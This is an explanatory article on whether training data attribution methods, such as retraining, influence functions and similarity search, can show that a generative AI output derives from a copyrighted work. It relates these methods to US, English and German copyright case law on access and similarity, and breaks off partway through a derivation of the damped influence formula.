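# Can training data attribution show that an AI output was derived from a particular work?

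## What does it mean to say that a training example produced an output?

A generative AI model is a program that produces text, images, music or code. Its developers train it by fitting it to a very large collection of existing examples, many of them copyrighted works. Training data attribution is the branch of machine learning that tries to trace a model's output back to those examples, and it includes any method that scores training examples by their effect on a given output. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu et al., 2025) dates the surge of work in this field to 2017, when Koh and Liang brought the influence function, a tool from robust statistics, into deep learning.

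Novelists, record labels and news publishers now want to know whether a particular output derives from one of their works, and so do the judges who hear their cases. But people use "derives from" for at least four different claims, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how developers build a model.

### From examples to parameters to outputs

A neural network, the kind of program behind these models, is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) gives a simplified example with two parameters, in which a company wants to predict sales from advertising. The company starts with a bad guess, that sales equal 2 times advertising plus 5,000, checks it against past records, and adjusts the two numbers until it has a better formula, such as 50 times advertising plus 7,500.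 A modern network has billions of parameters. Training starts them at random values and adjusts them using millions or billions of examples.

For a language model, each example is a stretch of text. The model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training software then computes the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction was. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The software then computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall if each parameter changed slightly. It shifts every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then takes the next batch of examples.

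One of the Copyright Office's examples is a line from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". A training step on it makes "people" slightly more probable after "there are few". A step on a different book, with the words "There are few sights sadder", adjusts the same parameters to make "sights" more probable. After enough steps the parameters reflect many books, and the finished model contains no record of which book changed which parameters. *Technological Aspects of Generative AI in the Context of Copyright* (Brando, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, calls this the traceability gap.

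To generate text, the software feeds the model a prompt, picks one token using the probabilities the model returns, adds it to the prompt and repeats. The pick is usually random, weighted by the probabilities, so the same prompt can give different answers. Under greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token, which removes this randomness. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, ran Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B with greedy decoding from the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" and got verbatim text from the first Harry Potter book. Many image models use diffusion instead. In training, they predict the noise that developers have added to captioned pictures. In use, they start from pure noise and remove it until a picture matching the caption appears.

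An output therefore has three immediate sources: the parameters, the prompt and the random draw. Training examples act on it only through the parameters.

### Four claims that sound alike

A songwriter who says that a model's lyric came from her song may mean that the song was in the training set. A list of the training files would settle that but little else. The EU's AI Act requires developers to disclose training data, but Livni, Moran and colleagues (2024) point out in *Credit Attribution and Stable Compression* that a disclosed list does not show whether a given piece of content drew on a given item. Statistical tests for membership in the training set have the same limit because, as Brando notes, they cannot measure degree of influence.

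She may mean that the lyric resembles her song. Anyone can check this by comparing the two, without access to the model. But resemblance can be accidental. Livni and colleagues quote the US Supreme Court's example in *Feist* (1991) of two poets, each ignorant of the other, who write identical poems. The Court counted both poems as original.

Or she may mean that the lyric would have been different if the developers had left her song out of the training data. This is a claim of causal derivation, meaning that training on a particular work changed the output. Most attribution methods try to measure this effect. The output doesn't have to resemble the work. A cookbook in the training set might change how a model words instructions for assembling a shelf, though nobody comparing the two texts would notice.

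Finally, she may mean that the model stores her song, which researchers call memorization. Lemley and Cooper explain that a model has memorized a passage when training has led it to put unusually high probability on that exact sequence. Memorization is a property of the model's parameters, so a model can have memorized the song even if no user ever prompts for it or a filter blocks it from the output. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, distinguish memorization from extraction, where a user deliberately gets the model to produce a copy, and from regurgitation, where the model produces one whatever the user intended. Courts have already disagreed about storage. A Munich court held in November 2025 that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics, while the English High Court held the same year that the image model Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing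 copy of Getty's photographs.

*Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024) describes a common practice among researchers of inferring a training image's impact from how closely the generated image resembles it, often as a sanity check on another method. This can work when the model has copied an image outright, but in other cases it treats evidence of resemblance as evidence of causation.

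### Removing one example, or many

The direct way to test causal derivation is to train the model again without the work. Let D be the training set, S the items to remove, and f some measurement on the model, for instance its loss on the lyric in question. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, define the effect of removing S as

effect(S) = f(model trained on D without S) − f(model trained on D).

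This is called the leave-one-out effect when S holds a single example and the leave-group-out effect when it holds several. If the measurement is loss, a positive value means that the model would have been worse at producing the lyric without those examples.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) explains that the classical definition treats training as deterministic, with one dataset always yielding the same model. Real training starts from random parameters and goes through the data in random order, so two runs on identical data give somewhat different models, and this difference can obscure the effect of one example. Researchers can repeat the training many times and average the results, but nobody will do this for a large commercial model. For *LoRIF* (2026), measuring the effect of removing each of just 50 examples took 2,550 training runs, because for each of 50 random seeds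 the researchers trained one full model and 50 models with one example missing. They matched the starting parameters and the order of the data within each seed, so that only the missing example differed.

Because training and generation both involve chance, it makes more sense to ask how a training example changes the probability of an output than whether the output would have appeared without it. David Lewis's 1973 theory explained causation through what would have happened otherwise. He later extended it to events that involve chance, proposing that one event depends causally on another if its chance would have been *much* lower without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates this with a bomb wired to a Geiger counter. Someone who turns up a dial and makes the explosion more likely has caused it, even though the bomb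 might have gone off anyway. The definition leaves open how much lower the chance must be, which matters below.

All of this treats a cause as necessary, meaning that the output would not have occurred without the work. Lawyers know the idea as the "but-for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. A sufficient cause is enough to bring about the result by itself, whether or not something else would also have done so. A cause can be sufficient without being necessary in cases of overdetermination, where several causes would each have been enough, so removing any one of them would not prevent the result. If several assassins shoot a victim at the same moment and each wound is fatal, the victim would still have died if any one of them had not fired.

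Lewis thought such cases too unclear to test a theory with, but courts have to decide them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Anglo-American courts hold each wrongdoer liable when each act was sufficient for the harm, even though none was necessary. They do the same in mixed cases, such as when any two of three acts would have been enough. These are rules of tort and criminal law, and copyright has its own tests, but they show that judges have long been willing to give up the but-for test when it would let every wrongdoer off.

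### Forty pages and one chorus

Training sets contain a lot of repeated text, so overdetermination is a common problem for attribution. In an example with invented figures, the chorus of a song appears on 40 web pages in a training set. Given the song's title, the trained model reproduces the chorus with probability 0.90. Retraining the model without one of the pages lowers that probability to 0.89, while retraining it without any of the 40 lowers it to almost zero.

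The leave-one-out effect of each page is a drop of 0.01, too small to distinguish from the random variation between training runs. Someone who tested the pages one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. The leave-group-out effect is a drop of about 0.90, nearly all of the model's ability to produce the chorus. The 40 single effects add up to only 0.40. If someone removed the pages one after another, the drops would have to total about 0.90, an average of 0.0225 per page, so later removals must cause larger drops than the first.

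The sum is even less accurate when the effect is measured by loss. A drop in probability from 0.90 to 0.89 adds about 0.011 to the loss, which comes to 0.45 for 40 pages. If the probability without any of those pages is one in ten thousand, removing all 40 actually adds about 9.1.

This is overdetermination in the strict sense if any one page would have been enough to teach the model the chorus. If it takes 30 pages, the case is closer to the mixed ones above. No single page is necessary in either case. *Integrated Influence* (2025) attributes the problem to removal itself, because deleting an example suppresses only the information unique to it and leaves whatever it shares with other examples.

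*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradient of the usual loss function contains a factor of one minus the probability of the correct token, so the gradient shrinks towards zero as that probability approaches one. By the time the fortieth page comes up in training, the model may already predict the chorus well, in which case the page changes the parameters very little. The same page would have changed them more if the earlier pages had been missing.

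Many practical methods still score a group by adding up individual scores, because doing so takes little computation. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) lists over-counting of near-duplicates as one result. The sum can be too high or too low, depending on which model the individual effects are measured from. If the model was trained on no copies, the first page added has a large effect and later ones add little, so summing the effect each page would have if added first overstates the total. If the model was trained on all 40, removing any one page has little effect, so the sum understates the total, as in the chorus example. Heo and colleagues add a correction for each pair of examples that push the model the same way, and their estimates track the results of actual retraining substantially better than plain sums do. They checked this on small models, none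 larger than a modest image classifier.

Yu and colleagues tested how repetition affects attribution by training a small language model on made-up facts, which it could have learned only from its training documents. They varied the number of documents stating each fact from 1 to 50 and measured how many of those documents existing attribution methods could find. On one task, a method called TRAK found about 90 percent of them when each fact had a single document and under 10 percent when it had 50. Another, EK-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 percent. Part of the failure arose because both methods average over whole documents, which obscures the few words that state the fact. Correcting for this raised the share found by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods and settings. Repetition therefore does not always prevent a method from finding the right documents, but finding all 50 would not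 show that the model needed any particular one.

This is fairly encouraging for the songwriter. Her claim concerns the song, which is on all 40 pages, so she needs the counterfactual that removes them all. Someone must first find those pages, including the ones with misquotations and cover versions. The case is harder if the 40 pages contain 40 different songs by different writers, all using the same stock rhyme. Removing all the pages would have the same effect as before, but no single writer could say that the output depended on their song.

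### The methods and the people who want them

Four families of method come up most often in this debate.

- Retraining builds the model again without the item and measures the difference.
- Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out effect from gradients and curvature, without retraining.
- Unlearning methods alter the finished model so that it forgets something, then measure what else has changed.
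- Similarity search ranks training examples by how close they are to the output, in wording or in the model's internal representation.

Retraining, influence functions and unlearning are meant to measure causal derivation. Similarity search measures resemblance, though people often read its rankings as causal. Deng and colleagues also describe methods that average an example's contribution over many possible training sets, of which Data Shapley is the best known. These methods can give credit to a page even when other pages could have replaced it. If only the 40 pages mattered, Data Shapley would give each of them 0.0225, but calculating this requires estimating what models trained on a great many different training sets would have produced.

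Creators want attribution partly for credit. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) observes that blanket licences can provide some kinds of payment without fine-grained tracing, but a writer can build a reputation as an expert only if readers learn whose work they are reading. Attribution also matters to users, who may otherwise plagiarize without knowing it.

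Licensing schemes differ in which claim they need. Brando suggests, among other things, royalties for every work in the dataset, which require only proof that the work is in it, and payments weighted by estimated influence, which require a causal measure. A scheme that paid by leave-one-out effect would underpay the works with the most copies on the web. In the chorus example, it would base payments on effects totalling 0.40, although the pages together accounted for 0.90.

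Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright. Most challenge training itself. Defendants in those cases concede that they copied the works into a training set but argue that the law permits it, so attribution has little to add. An increasing number of lawsuits concern outputs, and in these the claimant has to show copying in fact, usually through evidence of access and similarity. How far a removal test could help depends on what courts will accept as proof of copying.

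## What does copyright law require as proof that one work derives from another?

American courts usually take the elements of infringement from the Supreme Court's *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991). A claimant must prove that she owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original elements of her work. In that case, Rural, a Kansas telephone company, had refused to license its white pages to Feist, which published directories for larger areas, and Feist used the listings anyway. Of the 46,878 listings in Feist's 1983 directory, 1,309 were identical to Rural's, including four for fictitious subscribers that Rural had invented to detect copying.

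Rural lost despite very strong proof of copying, because Feist had copied nothing that copyright protects. Names, towns and telephone numbers are facts, and listing them alphabetically takes no creativity.

In copyright law, the word "copied" covers two separate requirements. Copying in fact means that the defendant's work came from the claimant's work and not from another source. Substantial similarity means that the two works are alike enough in their protected expression to infringe. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, separated the two in *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), after the songwriter Ira Arnstein accused Cole Porter of plagiarizing his songs. The court allowed experts to analyze the music to help a jury decide whether Porter had copied, but it left the question of whether he had taken too much to ordinary listeners. Charles Cronin, commenting on the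 case on a George Washington University site, notes that courts still use this two-part test.

Training data attribution can bear only on copying in fact, not on substantial similarity, which depends on comparing the two finished works. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, divides that comparison into two tests, and a claimant has to pass both. The extrinsic test covers specific expressive elements, excluding unprotected ones, and the intrinsic test covers how the works strike an ordinary reasonable observer. Manatt's *Ninth Circuit Inks Affirmance for Kat Von D* reports that, in a case about a tattoo, two of the court's judges called for replacing the intrinsic test, and Debevoise's *Copyright's Big Year* (2026) says a larger panel may reconsider it.

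### Identical works that do not infringe

Claimants must prove copying in fact because independent creation is lawful. In *Feist*, the U.S. Supreme Court defined a work as original if its author made it independently and with some minimal creativity. An original work can closely resemble an earlier one if the resemblance is accidental, as when two poets write identical poems without knowing of each other.

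Judge Learned Hand had used maps to explain the same idea in *Fred Fisher v. Dillingham* (1924). Two map makers who survey the same ground accurately will draw the same map. Each has a copyright in his own map, and neither infringes the other's. Hand contrasted this with patents, which a person can infringe by innocently building a machine that someone else has patented.

It follows that similarity, even to the point of identity, is only evidence of how the second work came about and is never infringement by itself. Direct evidence of copying is rare, because composers seldom admit to it or have witnesses. Claimants therefore usually rely on circumstantial evidence of access, meaning that the defendant had a reasonable opportunity to encounter the work, and of probative similarity, meaning likeness that suggests copying. Together these must persuade the judge or jury that copying is more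 likely than not, the ordinary standard in American civil cases.

Probative similarity need not involve anything that copyright protects. Rural's four invented subscribers were strong evidence of copying but gave Rural no protected expression to sue over. In a footnote in *Woodland v. Hill* (2025), the Ninth Circuit described the standard for probative similarity as much more forgiving than the one for substantial similarity. Judges have often confused the two, partly because they have used the term "substantial similarity" for both.

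### A reasonable chance to have heard it

Ronald Selle wrote a song called "Let It End" in one day in 1975. He played it two or three times around Chicago with his small band and sent it to eleven music companies. Eight returned it and three never replied. When he later heard the Bee Gees' "How Deep Is Your Love", he recognized the tune as his own, and a jury agreed with him. The trial judge overturned the verdict, and the Seventh Circuit upheld that decision in *Selle v. Gibb* (1984).

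Selle had no evidence that any of the companies had passed the song on, or that the Bee Gees or their associates had been in Chicago when he played it. The court required a reasonable possibility that the Bee Gees had had access to the song, and found only a bare one. It reasoned that if a composer had kept a song under lock and key, nobody could logically infer access from similarity, however close.

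A claimant can establish a reasonable possibility of access through a chain of events, such as both parties' dealings with the same publisher, or through wide dissemination of the work. There is no fixed number of copies that counts as wide dissemination. *Selle* cites one case in which 200,000 records, 2,000 professional copies of sheet music and several nationwide broadcasts supported an inference of access, and another in which almost 10,000 copies and national performances did not. The Ninth Circuit has found 17,000 copies of a home video too few.

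Those figures date from a time when works reached audiences through sales of physical copies. In *Woodland v. Hill*, the Ninth Circuit had to decide what counts as access when almost anything is online. Rodney Woodland, an artist and model, alleged that the musician Lil Nas X had copied twelve photographs from Woodland's Instagram page. Each post had between eight and seventy-five likes. Woodland argued that Instagram's recommendation software would probably have shown his photographs to Lil Nas X because the two men posted similar material.

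The court upheld the dismissal of Woodland's claim before trial. Instagram has more than a billion users, so two people having accounts there creates only a bare possibility that one saw the other's pictures. According to the documents Woodland cited, Instagram bases its recommendations on which accounts a user follows and which posts he likes or comments on, but Woodland had not plausibly alleged that Lil Nas X had interacted with his account or anything connected to it. Complaining of twelve photographs instead of one did not help his claim. The court warned that "availability should not be confused with access," but it left room for better-supported claims, since a platform that pushes posts to its users can make access easier to show.

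Five years earlier, the same court had suggested that a claimant might establish access with a trivial showing that the work was available on demand. Debevoise describes *Woodland* as tightening what claimants must plead.

*Woodland* suggests that the presence of the songwriter's song on a public web page would not by itself show that the model's developer collected it. Finding the song in the training files would be far better evidence than plaintiffs have in most cases against human authors. Selle, for example, could only speculate about what happened to his tapes.

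### Similarity that only copying explains

A claimant with little evidence of access can try to prove striking similarity. In *Arnstein* the Second Circuit described this as similarity so great that the two authors could not have reached the same result independently. Later courts have added that the similarity must rule out coincidence and a common source.

Selle also tried this approach. His expert, the music professor Arrand Parsons, compared the opening eight bars and found 24 notes identical in pitch and position, out of 34 in Selle's song and 40 in the Bee Gees'. In the last four bars, 14 notes in each song matched. Parsons testified that the songs could not have been written independently. Maurice Gibb of the Bee Gees even mistook a passage of Selle's song for his own when he heard it.

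The Seventh Circuit was unconvinced because Parsons had declined to say that only copying could explain the likeness. He had compared the two songs with each other but not with other popular music. An exhibit in the case placed them alongside a Lennon and McCartney song, Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and earlier Barry Gibb tunes, which also had at least superficial similarities. If the shared notes were common in the genre, both writers could have learned them from other music.

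The number of matching notes therefore matters less than how unusual the match is. The court gave examples of stronger evidence of copying, such as a mistake or an unexpected change of metre that appears in both works. It added that an intricate passage is less likely than a simple one to recur by chance, and that differences can also be evidence of copying when they look like clumsy attempts to disguise it.

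Courts disagree about whether striking similarity is enough to prove copying without other evidence of access. The Seventh Circuit required at least some other evidence that the work had been available to the defendant. Cronin notes that critics find this too hard on claimants. In *Three Boys Music v. Bolton* (2000), the Ninth Circuit stated that a claimant without proof of access can still make a case if the songs are strikingly similar. The difference may matter less than it seems, since a long and distinctive passage shared by two works is itself good evidence that the later author had somehow encountered the earlier work.

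### Copying without knowing it

A defendant can copy a work without intending to or realizing it. The owner of "He's So Fine", a 1963 hit for the Chiffons, sued George Harrison over his 1970 song "My Sweet Lord". Judge Richard Owen, who heard the case, *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd* (S.D.N.Y. 1976), questioned Harrison at length about where the notes had come from, and Harrison could not say.

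Owen compared the structure of the two songs. "He's So Fine" has a three-note figure repeated four times, then a five-note figure repeated four times, with an extra grace note in the second repetition of the longer figure. "My Sweet Lord" has the first figure four times and the second three times, with the same grace note in the same place. Harrison's expert acknowledged that although both figures were in the public domain, he had never come across them in this sequence. Access was easy to show, because "He's So Fine" had been number one in the United States for five weeks and was also a hit in England.

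Owen believed that Harrison had not copied deliberately. He concluded that Harrison had tried various combinations until one pleased him, and that it pleased him because he subconsciously remembered its success in a song he had consciously forgotten. Copying subconsciously was still infringement. When Harrison later recorded his own song, he left out the grace note, but Owen thought this made no legal difference because it did not change where the song had come from.

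*Three Boys* went considerably further. The Isley Brothers recorded "Love Is a Wonderful Thing" in 1964, and their record company released it as a single in 1966, but it never reached the Top 100. Michael Bolton released a song with the same title in 1991 and denied ever hearing theirs. The evidence of access was that he had listened to rhythm and blues as a teenager in Connecticut, disc jockeys remembered playing the record on stations in the north-east and Chicago, and he had once said of Ronald Isley, "I have all his stuff." Three experts on the genre had never heard of the Isleys' song. Bolton also pointed out that the Copyright Office had registered 129 songs under that title.

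The jury found for the Isley Brothers and awarded $5.4 million. The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict but said it might not have reached the same conclusion about access. *Three Boys* is therefore a weak guide to what counts as good evidence of copying, but it shows that a jury verdict can survive appeal on little evidence.

Neither court could examine the composer's memory, so each inferred what must have happened there from what he had probably heard and what he later wrote. His sincere denial did not settle the matter, and the claimant did not have to explain how his memory had worked.

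### Strong access does not excuse weak similarity

For decades the Ninth Circuit applied the inverse ratio rule, under which a claimant with strong evidence of access needed to show less similarity. It abolished the rule in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), where the trustee for the late guitarist Randy Wolfe claimed that the opening of "Stairway to Heaven" came from Wolfe's instrumental "Taurus". Wolfe's band and Led Zeppelin had performed at the same venue at least three times. Jimmy Page, who co-wrote "Stairway to Heaven", admitted owning the album with "Taurus" on it but denied knowing the piece. The jury found that Page and his co-writer had access to "Taurus", but it did not find the songs' original elements similar enough, so Led Zeppelin won.

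The old rule made some sense for copying in fact, because access and similarity combine as evidence. Invented figures can show how, though courts do not calculate this way. Suppose that, before anyone compares the songs, the evidence of access gives a one in ten chance that a composer drew on an earlier song. Suppose also that the resemblance is twenty times as likely if he did as if he did not. The odds of copying then rise from 1 to 9 against to 20 to 9 in favour, a probability of about 69 percent. If the evidence of access supports only a one in a thousand chance, the same resemblance raises the probability to about 2 percent. To make copying more likely than not, the claimant would then need a resemblance more than 999 times as likely under copying as without it, which is roughly what courts mean by striking similarity. If access was impossible, the probability of copying is zero however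 close the resemblance.

But the Ninth Circuit had also let the rule affect substantial similarity, where it makes no sense. How often Page had played "Taurus" doesn't change how much protected expression the finished songs share. The court pointed out that complete access with no similarity is not infringement, and that it is illogical to assume a sliding scale between that case and the others. It also objected that the rule favoured popular works, which are easier to come across, and that access means less when so much is available on demand. By then the Second, Fifth, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits had declined to adopt the rule, while the Sixth had adopted it.

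After *Skidmore*, access can still be evidence of copying in fact, but a claimant must separately prove substantial similarity, and proving access does not reduce the similarity required. In *Woodland*, the court declined to decide whether the reverse rule still applies, under which very close similarity would reduce the evidence of access a claimant needs.

A developer who trained a model on a song cannot plausibly deny access to it. Before *Skidmore*, that access might have helped the songwriter in the Ninth Circuit even if the model's lyric only faintly resembled hers, but it no longer helps her prove substantial similarity there.

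### Who has to prove what

In *Three Boys*, the Ninth Circuit said that proof of access and similarity creates a presumption of copying, which the defendant must rebut with proof of independent creation. But under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the general rule on presumptions in federal civil trials, the defendant only has to produce evidence against the presumption. The claimant still has to persuade the jury that the defendant copied, and should lose if the jury finds copying and independent creation equally likely.

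The most useful evidence of independent creation is a record of the work being made. The Bee Gees did not read or write music, so they composed by singing into a tape recorder. They played the court a tape from January 1977 on which Barry Gibb hums and sings while a keyboard player picks out the tune. The tape missed the beginning of the composition, but several witnesses supported it, and Selle did nothing to contradict them.

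Bolton also had a tape of himself writing his song, but it hurt his case more than it helped. On the tape, he asks his co-writer whether the tune they are working on is Marvin Gaye's "Some Kind of Wonderful". The trial judge thought a jury could reasonably infer that Bolton half recognized the earlier song and attributed it to the wrong singer. Bolton also relied on his long history as a songwriter, but the court observed that this was not direct evidence of how he had written this song.

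A recording of someone composing can show how a melody developed, but it cannot rule out that the idea was already in the composer's memory. The Bee Gees' tape was persuasive partly because there was so little reason to think they had ever heard Selle's song. If they had owned a copy, the same tape would have proved much less. An AI developer whose training set includes the claimant's work is in a similar position to a composer who owned a copy. Whether its model can create independently at all is a separate question.

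### England and Germany

English courts state the causal requirement more explicitly. In the leading case, *Francis Day & Hunter v. Bron* (1963), the publishers of the 1920s song "In a Little Spanish Town" claimed that a later song, "Why", reproduced its opening bars. The composer of "Why" denied consciously copying the earlier song but accepted that he might have heard it when he was younger. The trial judge found considerable similarity but was not satisfied that there had been any copying, conscious or unconscious, and the Court of Appeal upheld his decision.

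In *Francis Day*, Lord Justice Diplock explained that the claimant must show both an objective similarity between the works and a causal connection, meaning that the other work derives from the copyright work. The court accepted that unconscious copying could infringe, but held that close similarity and an opportunity to hear the song do not automatically amount to copying. A judge may infer copying from those facts or decline to. Bolton would very likely have won on the same evidence before the judge who heard *Francis Day*.

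German law calls what happened to the two poets *Doppelschöpfung*, or double creation. The second work does not infringe if its author really worked independently. German courts regard double creation as rare, because authors have so much freedom that two of them will seldom arrive at the same distinctive expression by chance. Extensive agreement between two works is therefore prima facie evidence that the later author used the earlier work, knowingly or not. The defendant can rebut this inference by showing facts that make another explanation a serious possibility, for instance that both authors drew on the same folk tune. German courts infer access largely from similarity, which the Seventh Circuit was unwilling to do for Selle.

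### A source does not have to be the only possible one

Courts in all three countries ask whether the claimant's work was a source of the defendant's, not whether the defendant could have produced the same thing without it. *Fred Fisher v. Dillingham* shows why this difference matters.

The case concerned "Dardanella", a popular song with a distinctive repeated figure in its accompaniment. Shortly after the song's popularity faded, Jerome Kern used an identical figure in the same way in his song "Ka-lu-a". Kern swore he had not knowingly copied it. Hand believed him but could not otherwise explain the match, and concluded that Kern had probably reproduced from memory a figure he had recently heard many times.

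The defence also argued that anyone could freely use the figure because substantially the same one already existed in Landon's arrangement of Weber's "Mermaid Song", which was in the public domain. Hand rejected this because there was no evidence that the composer of "Dardanella" had borrowed from Landon. Kern was free to use Landon's version, but he had no right to take the figure from "Dardanella". A person who does that, Hand wrote, "picks the brains of the copyright owner as much", whether the composition is old or new. He awarded the statutory minimum of $250 because he thought the copying had done no financial harm.

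An alternative source can still matter as evidence. If Kern had owned a well-worn copy of Landon's arrangement, Hand might have doubted that the figure came from "Dardanella". In *Selle*, the possibility of a common source was one reason the claim failed. But a source the defendant merely could have used is no defence once the claimant has shown which work he used.

The but-for test could give a different result in Kern's case. If Kern had never heard "Dardanella," he might have come across Landon's arrangement and written the same accompaniment, in which case "Dardanella" was not necessary to the result. Hand's reasoning does not depend on whether that would have happened. Similarly, if an AI model were trained on the 40 songs that share a stock rhyme, retraining it without one of them might show that the song was not necessary, but not that the song played no part in what the model learned.

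A large effect can also mislead, by suggesting copying where there was none. "My Sweet Lord" might never have existed if Harrison had not met Billy Preston or taken up the guitar, but neither of these is copying. If hearing the Chiffons had only persuaded him to write a gospel-flavoured song with a tune of his own, their record would have been a cause of his song but not the source of its melody. A claimant must connect her work to the particular expression she complains about, and a removal test that measures only whether the output changed is not nearly specific enough to show that connection.

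## What do influence functions calculate?

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect from the finished model, without retraining it. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s and 1980s to find which data points most affected a fitted model, usually in small datasets. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), Koh and Liang adapted it to neural networks. They use calculus to find how the model responds to a very slight change in an example's weight, then extrapolate from that to a full deletion.

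### Deriving the formula

Suppose the training set has n examples, z₁ to zₙ. Let θ stand for all the model's parameters and L(z, θ) for its loss on example z. Training looks for the parameters that minimize the average loss:

R(θ) = (1/n) × [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)]

The best parameters, θ*, minimize the average training loss R(θ). If one example, z, gets a little extra weight ε, training minimizes R(θ) + ε L(z, θ) instead. Setting ε to −1/n is the same as removing z, because it cancels z's share of the average.

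At the minimum of a smooth function the gradient, written ∇, is zero. So ∇R(θ*) = 0 before the change. Afterwards the best parameters have moved by some amount Δ, and

∇R(θ* + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ* + Δ) = 0.

If Δ is small, the first term is approximately HΔ. H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that records how fast the gradient of R changes as each parameter moves. In other words, it measures how sharply the loss curves. The second term is approximately ε ∇L(z, θ*), because ε and Δ are both small and their product is smaller still. That leaves HΔ + ε ∇L(z, θ*) ≈ 0. Multiplying by the inverse matrix H⁻¹ and setting ε to −1/n gives the shift in the parameters when z is removed:

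Δ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The songwriter cares about an output, not about parameters. Let f be a measurement on the model, such as its loss on the disputed lyric. By the chain rule, a small shift in the parameters changes f by the gradient of f times the shift:

f(without z) − f(with z) ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The raised T means taking the dot product of the two lists of numbers, which is multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. As before, a positive score means the model would be worse at producing the lyric without z. Many papers, including *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025), use the opposite sign because they measure the effect of adding weight to z.

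The training example's gradient, ∇L, shows how the loss on that example would change if the trained parameters changed slightly. It is close to zero if the model fits the example almost perfectly. The output's gradient, ∇f, shows which parameters the output is sensitive to. Koh and Liang describe the Hessian as the resistance of the other training examples to the removal of one. If many of them constrain the same parameters, removing one changes those parameters little.

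The formula does not compare the content of the two works. In Koh and Liang's experiments with a network trained to distinguish dogs from fish, some of the training images that most helped it recognize a particular fish were pictures of dogs.

### Four numbers

The calculation is simple enough to do by hand when the model has a single parameter, θ. Suppose the training data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, the model predicts θ for each of them, and the loss is the squared error, (x − θ)². The θ that minimizes the total loss is the mean, 4.

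To estimate the effect of removing the 10, we start with the gradient of its loss at θ = 4, which is −2 × (10 − 4) = −12. The second derivative of the squared error is 2 for every data point, so H = 2. The predicted shift in θ is (1/4) × (1/2) × (−12) = −1.5. The true shift is −2, because the mean falls from 4 to 2 when only 1, 2 and 3 remain.

The error comes from the small product that the derivation dropped. Dropping it assumes that the curvature, H, stays the same after the 10 is removed, but the 10 supplied a quarter of it. If H falls from 2 to 1.5, the formula gives −12 / (4 × 1.5) = −2, which is the true shift. With a thousand numbers instead of four, the error would be about 0.1 percent of the true shift.

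The error grows further when a group is removed. The score for the 3 is +0.25, so the scores for the 3 and the 10 add up to an estimated shift of −1.25. Removing both actually takes the mean from 4 to 1.5, a shift of −2.5, which is twice the estimate.

The final step, from parameters to output, adds its own error. Suppose f is the squared error on a new value of 8. When the mean falls from 4 to 2, f rises from 16 to 36, an increase of 20. The gradient of f at 4 is −8, and the estimated change in the mean is −1.5, so the formula predicts an increase of −8 × −1.5 = 12. The prediction has the right sign but is only 60 percent of the actual increase.

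### Why neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that training reached a true minimum, that the loss curves upwards in every direction, and that removing the example changes the parameters only slightly. The second condition guarantees that there is just one minimum and that H has an inverse. Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, meets all three conditions when trained with a standard adjustment called regularization. When Koh and Liang removed images from a training set of 55,000 handwritten digits and retrained a logistic regression, the predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes.

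Many settings of a neural network's parameters fit the data equally well. The loss is flat in some directions, and it may curve downwards in others before training has finished. Developers often stop training early to save computing power or prevent overfitting. In these cases, H may have no usable inverse.

The usual fix is damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. In the four-number example, λ = 2 would raise the curvature from 2 to 4 and halve the predicted shift to −0.75. Damping makes the calculation stable but also changes the answer. Deng and colleagues note that accuracy is sensitive to λ, which is hard to choose without knowing the true effects. Researchers also often replace H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation whose curvature is never negative.

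Koh and Liang tested the damped formula on an image network that had not finished training. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86, which suggested that the broken assumptions might not matter much. But the network had only 2,616 parameters. Also, after deleting an image, they continued training from the existing parameters instead of starting over, so the network had already been trained on that image.

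### The question the damped formula answers

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) divided the disagreement between influence functions and retraining in neural networks into five parts. Three arise because the formula starts from the trained model, whereas retraining starts from scratch, because damping holds the parameters near their current values, and because the network was not trained to convergence. The other two are approximation errors, from treating a curved response as a straight line and from inverting the Hessian inexactly. In nearly all their experiments, these two errors accounted for much less of the disagreement than the other three parts.

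They concluded that the damped formula gives a fairly accurate answer to a different question. They called the quantity it estimates the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. If θˢ are the parameters at the end of training, whether or not it has converged, the PBRF for removing z is the θ that minimizes

(1/n) × [D₁ + … + Dₙ] − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖².

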